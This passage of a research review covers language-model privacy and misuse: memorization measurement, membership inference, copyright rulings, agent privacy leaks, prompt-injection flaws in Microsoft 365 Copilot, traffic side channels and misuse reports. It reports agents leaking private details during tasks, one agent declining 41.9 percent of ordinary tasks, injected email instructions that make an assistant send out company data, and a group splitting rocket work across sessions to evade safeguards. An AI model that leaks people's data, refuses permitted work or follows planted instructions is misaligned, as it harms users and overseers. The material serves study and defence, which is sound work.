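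Cooper is not neutral, having co-written the book study with Ahmed and helped to design a competing measure. But the criticism rests on the criticised study's published method and numbers, which anyone can check. Cooper also accepts that the longest passages in that study, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extractions. Ahmed and colleagues guarded against both problems in the book study by counting only blocks of at least 100 words and by giving the models only a book's opening. They also tested a novel published in July 2025, after the four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the first phase.

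### The matched comparison

A minimum length is only a rule of thumb. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, replace it with a measurement of how often a model reproduces text that it has not seen. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B.
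2. They took another 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. These were the controls.
3. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue by greedy decoding.
4. They checked whether the continuation matched the real text exactly, first for 10 tokens and then for 50.
5. They compared the rate for the training passages with the false-positive rate that the controls implied.

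| Length of the match | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls | False positives as a share of apparent extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

Someone who tested only the training passages would have concluded that the model had memorized 7.54 percent of them. The controls show that predictability alone would account for about a quarter of those 10-token matches, but they can't show which ones. For 50 tokens, even the low false-positive rate is an overestimate, because it came from a single control passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

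The same comparison shows that asking a chatbot to repeat a sentence does not test whether it has memorized that sentence. A chatbot will usually repeat whatever sentence it is given. The researchers tried this with 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and the model repeated both at the same rate.

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can do more than count matches. They calculate the probability that the model would generate each control passage, rank the results, and use a high-ranking control as the threshold. If they accepted one false alarm per thousand and had 5,000 controls, they would count a passage as memorized only if its probability was higher than that of the fifth-ranked control. Long matches are rarer than short ones but are much better evidence of memorization. At about this false-alarm rate, and after subtracting the expected false alarms,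 Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found memorization in 2.64 percent of the training passages using 50-token endings, but in only 1.06 percent using 10-token endings.

The researchers adapted the method to whole books by pairing a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer one by the same author. They set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability the model gave to any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. One of the newer books, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model would have seen many times. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

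Much of this memorized text would never appear in practice. The thresholds for counting a passage as memorized were as low as 10⁻²⁷, because the model gives even smaller probabilities to exact 50-token passages it has not seen. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can clear that threshold, but producing it with 95 percent certainty would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 tries per passage, a person could extract 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 percent if near-copies count. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it clears the threshold and a realistic number of tries would produce it.

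### Finding out whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It can do harm even if the attacker extracts no text. If a clinic for sexually transmitted infections trains a model on its patients' notes, an employer who learns that a man's note was included knows that he went there. In a simple version of membership inference, the attacker checks whether the model gives the text a higher probability than similar texts. In a version that takes more computation, the attacker trains many models, some with the text and some without, and learns how their behaviour differs.

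*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well such attacks work. In careful tests, existing methods did no better than random guessing on pre-training data. A model usually sees each passage only once in pre-training, among a vast number of others, so the passage leaves little trace. Whole novels have still been extracted because a famous novel appears many times on the web, in full and in quotation, while these tests mostly concern ordinary passages.

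Earlier studies had reported more success because of a flaw in their design. They compared old texts from the training data with newer texts outside it. Old and new texts also differ in subject and wording, so an attack could tell them apart without detecting any trace of training. The Wikipedia comparison also separates its passages by date, so it could have a similar problem. If the entries from 2024 are harder to predict because they contain new names and events, the controls will make the false-positive rate look too low, and some text that is only predictable will be counted as memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how closely the two groups match.

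Membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data, the smaller collection that developers use to adapt a finished model to a particular job. Developers often train on this data several times, and each record makes up a larger share of it. Fine-tuning data is also more likely to be sensitive. Although the contractor called the invented hospital's extra training "continued pre-training", the hospital's notes are probably at greater risk than the web pages in the model's original training data, because the collection is smaller and the model is trained on it more times. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from any one record, protects against membership inference but can make the model less useful.

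Pre-training data may not stay safe as attacks improve. Du and colleagues describe two newer attacks that work better than earlier ones. One combines weak signals from many sentences to judge whether a whole document was in the training data. The other trains hundreds of models for comparison, which few attackers can afford.

### What is at stake

Extraction can harm people even when the information was never secret. The person whose contact details were extracted from GPT-2 had put them online for a software project, but a chatbot could give them to a stranger who asked about something else. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues call this a failure of "contextual integrity", the principle that information should stay in the setting it was shared for. The harm is also hard to undo, because nobody can simply find a person's record in the weights and delete it.

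A central question in copyright law is whether a model that has memorized a book is a copy of the book. If it is, a company may infringe copyright by making the model, and anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if the model never outputs any of the text. If it is not, only the output can infringe. The courts that have reached this question disagree. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright.

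In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, and OpenAI appealed. The same month as that ruling, a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs it had learned from. In July 2026, the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges held that memorization in the model was a form of copying, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in an altered form.

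American courts have mostly considered whether training on copyrighted work is legal. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta, finding that training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both cases the authors who sued lacked convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. An appeals court has since ruled against a legal research company, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed the case was not about generative AI. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the wider question of whether training is fair use was still unsettled on 5 November 2026. In one of the main cases, against OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026) has urged the judge not to rely on the two California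 decisions.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic. Under such a test, the number of tries and the cost would matter a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three-quarters of a Harry Potter novel for $2.44 with no refusal to overcome, which looks straightforward. Most of the memorized text from *The Da Vinci Code* would not count as a copy under this test, because no realistic number of tries would extract it. Faulty measurements could also mislead a court. Cooper published the criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* after current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study as evidence.

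## How deployed systems leak conversations and connected data

The hospital's assistant could leak Anna Berg's history even if the hospital had removed every patient note from the training data. Once engineers connect the assistant to the records system, the software fetches her file when a doctor asks about her and adds it to the text the model reads. That text also contains the conversation so far, any facts the assistant has saved about its user, and anything its tools retrieve, such as emails or web pages. The model can repeat any of this without having memorized it in training.

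Retraining the model does little to prevent such leaks. The hospital's engineers can instead limit what reaches the model, what its tools can do and how long conversation records are kept.

### The wrong reader

The simplest leak happens when an assistant shows someone a document they should not see. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails and files, and shows employees only what they already have permission to open. Security experts cited by John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, say the problem is that employees have permission to open too much. The layoffs story was invented, but Copilot could reveal a real staffing plan if someone had stored it in a folder opened to the whole company years earlier and a colleague asked about next year's budget.

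The remedy is to give each account, and any assistant acting for it, permission to open only the files its work requires. Someone has to review the old folders, and some employees will lose access to files they occasionally need.

Permissions control who can open a file, but not where its contents go next. Berg's doctor may read her whole medical history and send it to a surgeon. But the assistant would leak that history by including it in a letter telling her employer that she is on sick leave.

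The difference is one of contextual integrity, the principle that explains why extracting even published contact details from GPT-2 was harmful. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's full theory, each setting has norms about the people involved, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidence between doctor and patient. A flow of information that breaks those norms is wrong. The letters to the surgeon and the employer contain the same facts but go to different recipients. Marking Berg's file "secret" would not help the assistant tell the letters apart, since the label would block both or neither.

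*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymization had more effect than the recipient's trustworthiness on how people judged a flow of information.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether agents follow such norms when nobody is attacking them. It gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks involving an invented person's messages, calendar, shopping and to-do lists, and specified for each task which details the output had to include and which it had to leave out. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9 percent of tasks. The table shows three of the agents.

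| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked something | Declined the task | Leaked, among tasks not declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The last column divides the leak rate by the share of tasks the agent did not decline. For GPT-5.4, that is 18.8 / (1 − 0.419), or 32.4 percent. Its low overall rate therefore came partly from declining tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did most of its tasks and chose more carefully which details to include.

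These rates are better suited to comparing agents and don't measure the risk in ordinary use. The software that generated the tasks favoured those in which other models had both done the job and leaked something, so the tasks were unusually hard.

Goel and Gurevych also ran some agents in working apps. In one run, the user said that Nora had asked for a status update, and told Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send her "the remaining" items. The agent sent all twelve, including four that were scored as leaks, which were items about the plumber, the vet, the dry-cleaner and an outside business contact. That scoring is debatable, since a human assistant might have read the request the same way. But the run shows why permissions alone are not enough, because the agent needed to read the list to do the job.

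A short instruction to name the recipient and what was appropriate for that person before writing reduced leaks by three of the agents. Among tasks they did not decline, the average leak rate fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent. The share of outputs containing everything required rose from 63.2 to 86.3 percent. A separate model that checked each finished message also reduced leaks, but it had no information about the task and deleted so much that only 22.5 percent of outputs still contained everything required.

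### Facts the assistant has saved

Many assistants save facts about their users for later conversations. A woman might tell an assistant about her depression while asking for help with sleep. If the assistant mentions the depression months later in an email to her colleague, it has moved the fact into a setting with different norms. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which also uses the example of an email to a colleague, argues that such a transfer can be a privacy harm even if the user chose to turn memory on. It recommends that systems track the setting each fact came from, instead of retrieving facts by topic alone.

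*HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a rule that a system should recall only the facts a task needs. It tested one system, MilaMem, with and without this rule. The 729 tasks contained some details that the assistant was allowed to pass on and others that it was not.

| Set-up | Forbidden details leaked | Allowed details included | Answers both helpful and free of leaks |
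|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.20% | 26.45% | 33.20% |
| Facts given in the prompt | 50.78% | 96.54% | 29.08% |
| MilaMem | 35.32% | 63.13% | 30.86% |
| MilaMem, necessary facts only | 16.67% | 57.49% | 45.95% |

The rule cut leaks by more than half, while the share of helpful answers, including those that leaked, fell only from 74.90 to 70.10 percent. Even with the rule, about a third of the helpful answers leaked something. Without it, MilaMem and the other memory systems tested each gave fewer answers that were both helpful and free of leaks than an assistant with no memory.

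Making a model more helpful may make it leak more private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness can learn to volunteer what it remembers, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Models also misjudge who should receive information when people ask for it directly. In simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), models shared private information with people who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with people who were not.

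*Privacy Conductor* (2026) therefore argues for limiting which documents reach a model rather than relying on the model's judgement, which can change with small variations in a case. This is safer when the task doesn't require a document at all, but it helps less with Nora's message, where the suitable and unsuitable items were on the same list.

### Instructions hidden in an email

An assistant that reads incoming email also reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them against its user's wishes. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach the model to treat the email only as information, but the sequence itself does not enforce that distinction.

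For data to escape, the assistant must be able to read something private and send it out, by email or some other means. Du and colleagues describe attacks in which a model puts saved facts about its user into a web address, so that opening the address sends them to the attacker. They also describe a tool, disguised as a weather service, that used an agent's real banking tools to look up account balances.

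On 3 December 2026, the research group Cato AI Labs disclosed three such flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each attack began with an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant could then send out confidential company data, even if the victim never opened the email or clicked on anything. Faisal reports that researchers found the flaws, that Microsoft patched all three, and that Cato knew of no affected customers. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), however, suggests real thefts by referring to a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

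ReLeak was at least the third such disclosure about Copilot in six months. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described CoSnitch, an attack that chained several flaws, used malicious links and planted material in the assistant's saved memory. Planted memories are a particular concern because they can affect later conversations, after the original message is gone. Microsoft patched the CoSnitch flaws as well.

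The usual defence is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. In its weaker form, the system labels everything it fetches as information, and developers train the model not to follow instructions in text with that label. Because the label only influences the model's behaviour, an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. Faisal reports that the ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection.

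In a stronger form, ordinary software makes the decision instead of the model. It works out which actions the task needs from the user's request alone, before the model reads any outside text, and blocks the rest. If a manager asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant can read mail but can't send any or open outside web addresses. Hidden instructions may still distort the summary, but they can't make the assistant send it to a stranger. The drawback is that the assistant can't carry out a request to "do what Tom asks in his email", because the necessary actions depend on text it is not supposed to obey.

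Narrow permissions reduce the damage when separation fails, since an assistant can't send out a file it can't open. It is harder to say how much protection these designs give in practice. Du and colleagues discuss defences but report no measured effects, and they conclude that finding a strategy to cover the full range of such thefts is still an open challenge.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

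Someone can learn what a conversation is about without reading a word of it. Chat services encrypt the data they exchange with users, which hides the content from a café's wifi operator or an internet provider. But encryption barely changes the size of each message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Many services also send an answer one token at a time, so that the user can start reading immediately. An observer therefore sees a series of small packets. Their sizes vary with the lengths of the tokens, and their timing depends on how fast the model produces them. Security researchers call this kind of indirect evidence a side channel.

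In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much packet sizes and timing reveal about conversations with 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, put each to a model 100 times, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the packet data and tested it on versions of the question it had not seen.

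They scored the software on how well it found the target conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect score is 100 percent, and guessing would score about 46 percent, the share of target conversations in the mixture. For 17 of the 28 models, the best attack scored above 97 percent.

A real eavesdropper would have a much harder task, because few people ask about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for every one on that topic. They estimated that, for 17 models, the software could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms.

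That estimate is sensitive to even a very low rate of false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent conversations, it would raise one false alarm for every target conversation while finding only a fifth of the targets, so only about 17 percent of its alarms (0.2 / 1.2) would be right. An experiment with fewer than 12,000 innocent conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms fell from 100 to 10.5 percent when the software had to find half the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 innocent conversations would produce that drop. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading. The attack clearly picks up information about the topic, but its value for mass surveillance is less certain.

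Services can disguise the traffic by padding each message with random extra data, sending several tokens together, or mixing in fake packets.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every message |
| Five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

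All these figures are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because the defences helped it less than they helped other models. Adding fake packets lowered the score of an attack on Grok 3 mini that used only packet sizes from 90.0 to 72.1 percent. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried it on. They judged that even the modest effect of padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques.

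OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes by November 2025, after the researchers collected these results. Some other companies declined, and several never replied.

Later work suggests that the signal is not limited to one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of six kinds of request a user had made. Their accuracy was 76.7 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. They used open-weight models on their own computers, so the result doesn't show whether the commercial fixes work. They also had only ten prompts for each kind of request, and the software might be less accurate on more varied prompts.

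Response times can leak information even to someone without access to other customers' network traffic. Du and colleagues explain that some services save computing by storing the processed opening of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way. A customer whose reply starts unusually fast can therefore infer that somebody else has sent the same opening. Keeping a separate store for each customer would prevent this, but the service would have to repeat some of the work.

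### Chats that become public

Many chatbots let a user share a conversation through a link. People tend to treat such a link as private because only those they send it to have the address. Du and colleagues report that search engines could find shared ChatGPT conversations, and that deleting a conversation from the user's history did not remove the shared copy. OpenAI responded by letting users choose whether search engines could show their chats.

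Conversations can also become public when a company leaves its stored records unprotected. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported in October that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed in online storage. More than 144,000 were chat logs containing personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) adds that there were business documents too. The news site Cybernews discovered the exposure. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied the files.

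A chat often passes through several companies, and the user may know of only one. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested this chain for the security firm Dragos by placing fake secrets in about two million prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, describes the method. Each secret, such as a password or the key to an empty account, went to one provider in one prompt. Moore controlled the systems the secrets appeared to unlock, so any attempt to use a secret showed which provider had leaked it.

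Over five months, the test revealed breaches at three providers, which had not noticed them. It also found resellers that recorded prompts, and services that ignored settings meant to stop them from keeping any data. The method detects thieves only if they try to use what they stole, so it probably missed some leaks.

Short retention periods limit how much data can be stolen. If use is steady, a service that deletes chats after 30 days holds about a twenty-fourth as many as one that keeps them for two years. However, users lose their older conversations, and the operator has fewer records for investigating misuse. Moore's results show that the main weakness of this defence is that customers can choose a setting but usually can't check that every company in the chain obeys it.

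Deletion also comes too late if a website passes a conversation on while the user is typing. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot websites, including some for health and legal advice. It found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which can link a conversation to a name. A title such as "Coping after a miscarriage" may reveal as much as the chat itself. The defence is to leave tracking software off the pages where people talk to the chatbot.

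### Private facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also infer and reveal personal facts that no document states, such as a woman's home town from her complaint about a ferry. Working out such facts used to take an expert a long time. Du and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4 inferred eight kinds of personal detail from people's online posts about as well as human analysts did, even though the analysts had extra information.

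Many of these studies used selected texts rich in clues, and the models would probably do worse on someone's ordinary posts. But newer systems also collect and sort the raw posts. One identified some Reddit users by comparing the traits it had inferred with public profiles elsewhere.

How accurately chatbots infer personal information depends on the trait. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what chatbots stated or inferred about their users. Inferences about where a user lived received a high score in 66.66 percent of cases, compared with 45.45 percent for those about family. The groups may have been small, since 5 out of 11 is 45.45 percent, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A guess that is wrong half the time can still harm the user if an employer or a jealous partner believes it.

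*Beyond PII* (2025) found that tools that remove names and places from a text are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that only one city has.

Contextual integrity explains why the woman who posted about her late ferry has a complaint even though she published every clue herself. She was writing for people who might share her annoyance, and the norms of that exchange did not include helping a stranger find her home. Narrow permissions and padded traffic don't protect her, because her posts were public. A chat service can reduce what a thief could infer about its users by storing less of what they write, but it has no control over posts that anyone can copy.

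## What misuse looks like and how it is measured

The fraudster who used the hospital's assistant to write a refund letter had an account, so once patients complained, the hospital could look up his requests. Companies that run large commercial models can examine their users' requests too, and some publish what they find. One such report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven groups: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and the copying of models, which counts as misuse here only if it breaks the law.

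### The main forms of misuse

Anthropic describes a hacking group with links to Russian espionage that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Security companies normally slow such groups down by learning to detect their malicious programs, which forces the attackers to write new ones. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its programs and rewrite them until the products no longer did. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the process. The group stole the emails of at least two makers of drone parts, among other things.

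Anthropic's fraud cases include a network of fake dating apps and a French-speaking criminal who was building an online shop for stolen payment cards. Criminals in the same circle also stole the access keys that let companies use paid AI models. When they used a stolen key, the victim paid the bill and appeared to be making the requests.

An influence operation tries to change what people believe while hiding who is behind it. A French advertising agency used Claude, Anthropic's model, to fill about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some articles told the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles, but most drew little visible response from real readers. In the Central African Republic, a propagandist working for Russia used Claude to prepare material that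 a radio station broadcast daily. Writing took less work with Claude in both cases, but the second operation reached listeners through a station that already had an audience.

Surveillance becomes misuse when it violates people's rights. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a monitoring system for the state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It could compile a file on any phone number and did not require the officer to provide a court order. Claude wrote software for the system, but a separate model on the agency's own computers analysed the calls and messages. Closing the consultant's account therefore ended his design work with Claude but left the system running.

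The weapons cases range from drones to rockets. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for a rocket, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

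The five biological cases are harder to classify because misuse depends on intention, and Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The cases are therefore better described as suspected misuse. In one, a researcher used Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also help someone create one. The researcher had disguised their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which broke the company's rules but does not prove that they meant to hurt anyone.

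A count of openly harmful requests can miss misuse, because individual requests may look innocent even when their purpose is clear to investigators. A Russian purchasing manager asked for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents, all ordinary office work. Together, the requests amounted to a plan to get European goods to Russian government and defence customers despite trade controls.

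### Uplift and its baseline

A model's presence in a crime does not tell us how much it contributed. Researchers use the word uplift for how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it. Anthropic's investigators look for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One simple way to express it is as a ratio:

uplift = result with the model / result without the model

The uplift depends on which result one measures. Suppose the hospital's fraudster can write 20 letters a day by hand and 200 with the assistant. The uplift in letters is a factor of 10. But suppose one in 100 of his handwritten letters fools somebody, compared with one in 400 of those he writes with the assistant. He then gains 0.2 victims a day by hand and 0.5 with the assistant, so the uplift in victims is only a factor of 2.5.

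Measured uplift also depends on what "without the model" means, because a person who lacks a language model still has search engines, textbooks and discussion forums. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the increase over what someone could achieve with public tools alone. If a model recites instructions that are already easy to find, the transcript may look alarming even though the uplift is close to zero.

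Some developers use another model as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from a new model, Beam, and ten others did so with an existing one, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to estimate what Beam's release would add when Kimi K3 is already available. But even if both groups did equally well, both models could still help much more than the internet does. And if every developer compared its model only with the previous one, many small increases could add up to a large one that no trial had detected. With ten people in each group, the Beam trial could not reliably detect a small increase, and according to the report, its result was not statistically significant.

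Threat reports have no baseline, because nobody can observe the Malian consultant trying to build the same system without Claude. Anthropic writes that several of the hacking campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This judgement is plausible and the investigators are experienced, but they had no comparison group to test it against.

### Trials with novices

Controlled trials compare people who are given a model with people who have only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to both models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the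 participants spent four hours each weekday on tasks that together mimic how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence.

Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

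| Share completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasts came from a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents expected models to more than double the success rate.

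The group with models did slightly worse, but the difference means little because only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. At such low completion rates, Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Their result is compatible with a success rate in the group with models of anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

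The group with access to models did better on most of the other measures. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

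The models seemed to contain more knowledge than the novices could use. In reflections published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But virologists write precise questions and can spot a bad answer. In the trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

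Models helped novices far more with work done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task each, either with models or with only the internet. Overall, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87.

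Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model. Models working alone often did better than novices with models, so some participants must have been asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. People who learn to use these systems well could therefore gain more than the trial suggests.

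Both trials used models from about the same generation, so progress in AI cannot explain the gap between their results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This reading is reasonable, and it means a high score on a biology test is weak evidence that a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

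Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, tested a stage in between, writing attack plans. Their participants had taken some college science but were not specialists. Some planned with a model and others with a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In several of the four weapons areas, some plans made with a model contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. High-quality instructions are therefore not enough to establish uplift.

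The trial also measured how much a model improves an existing plan. One group wrote plans without a model on the first day and revised them with a model on the second. No group revised its plans without a model, so part of any improvement may have come from having another day to think.

All these trials take months, but developers replace their models several times a year. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published results for models from the previous summer. Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but by September it could no longer give that assurance for its current models.

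### A score for 832 banned accounts

Trials measure what volunteers can do with a model, but criminals may want different things from it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used Anthropic's records to study actual misuse by 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose records contained enough detail to identify the person's techniques, so the sample was not random and did not include every banned account. They then matched the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

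Most people had used the model to prepare. Two-thirds of the accounts, 560 in all, had used it to write malicious software, while only 54 had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (0 to 35 points)** covers how clearly the person intends harm, how skilled they are, how they avoid detection, and what other intelligence suggests about them.
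- **Vulnerability (0 to 35 points)** covers how far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is. Tools that let a model carry out actions by itself get the most points.
- **Impact (0 to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement.

In an invented example, a man with little technical skill tells a coding agent that he wants to steal passwords, and it writes him a working program. Investigators give his account 22 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and, because they know of no victim, 0 for impact. The total of 47 is almost exactly the average of 46.8 for the 832 accounts.

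Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, which would give this man a score of zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to catch someone who has a working weapon before he uses it. They say the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The score does not measure uplift either, although the researchers describe it as a measure of how much AI helped. An expert hacker with excellent cover might get 33 points for threat, 10 for vulnerability because the model added little, and 4 for impact. This also totals 47, even though the model helped the novice far more. Judging uplift would require at least the vulnerability points on their own, and even those aren't compared with what the person could have done unaided.

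The share of accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators became better at finding serious offenders, or at recognising the harm they had done, the share would rise even if the offenders had not changed.

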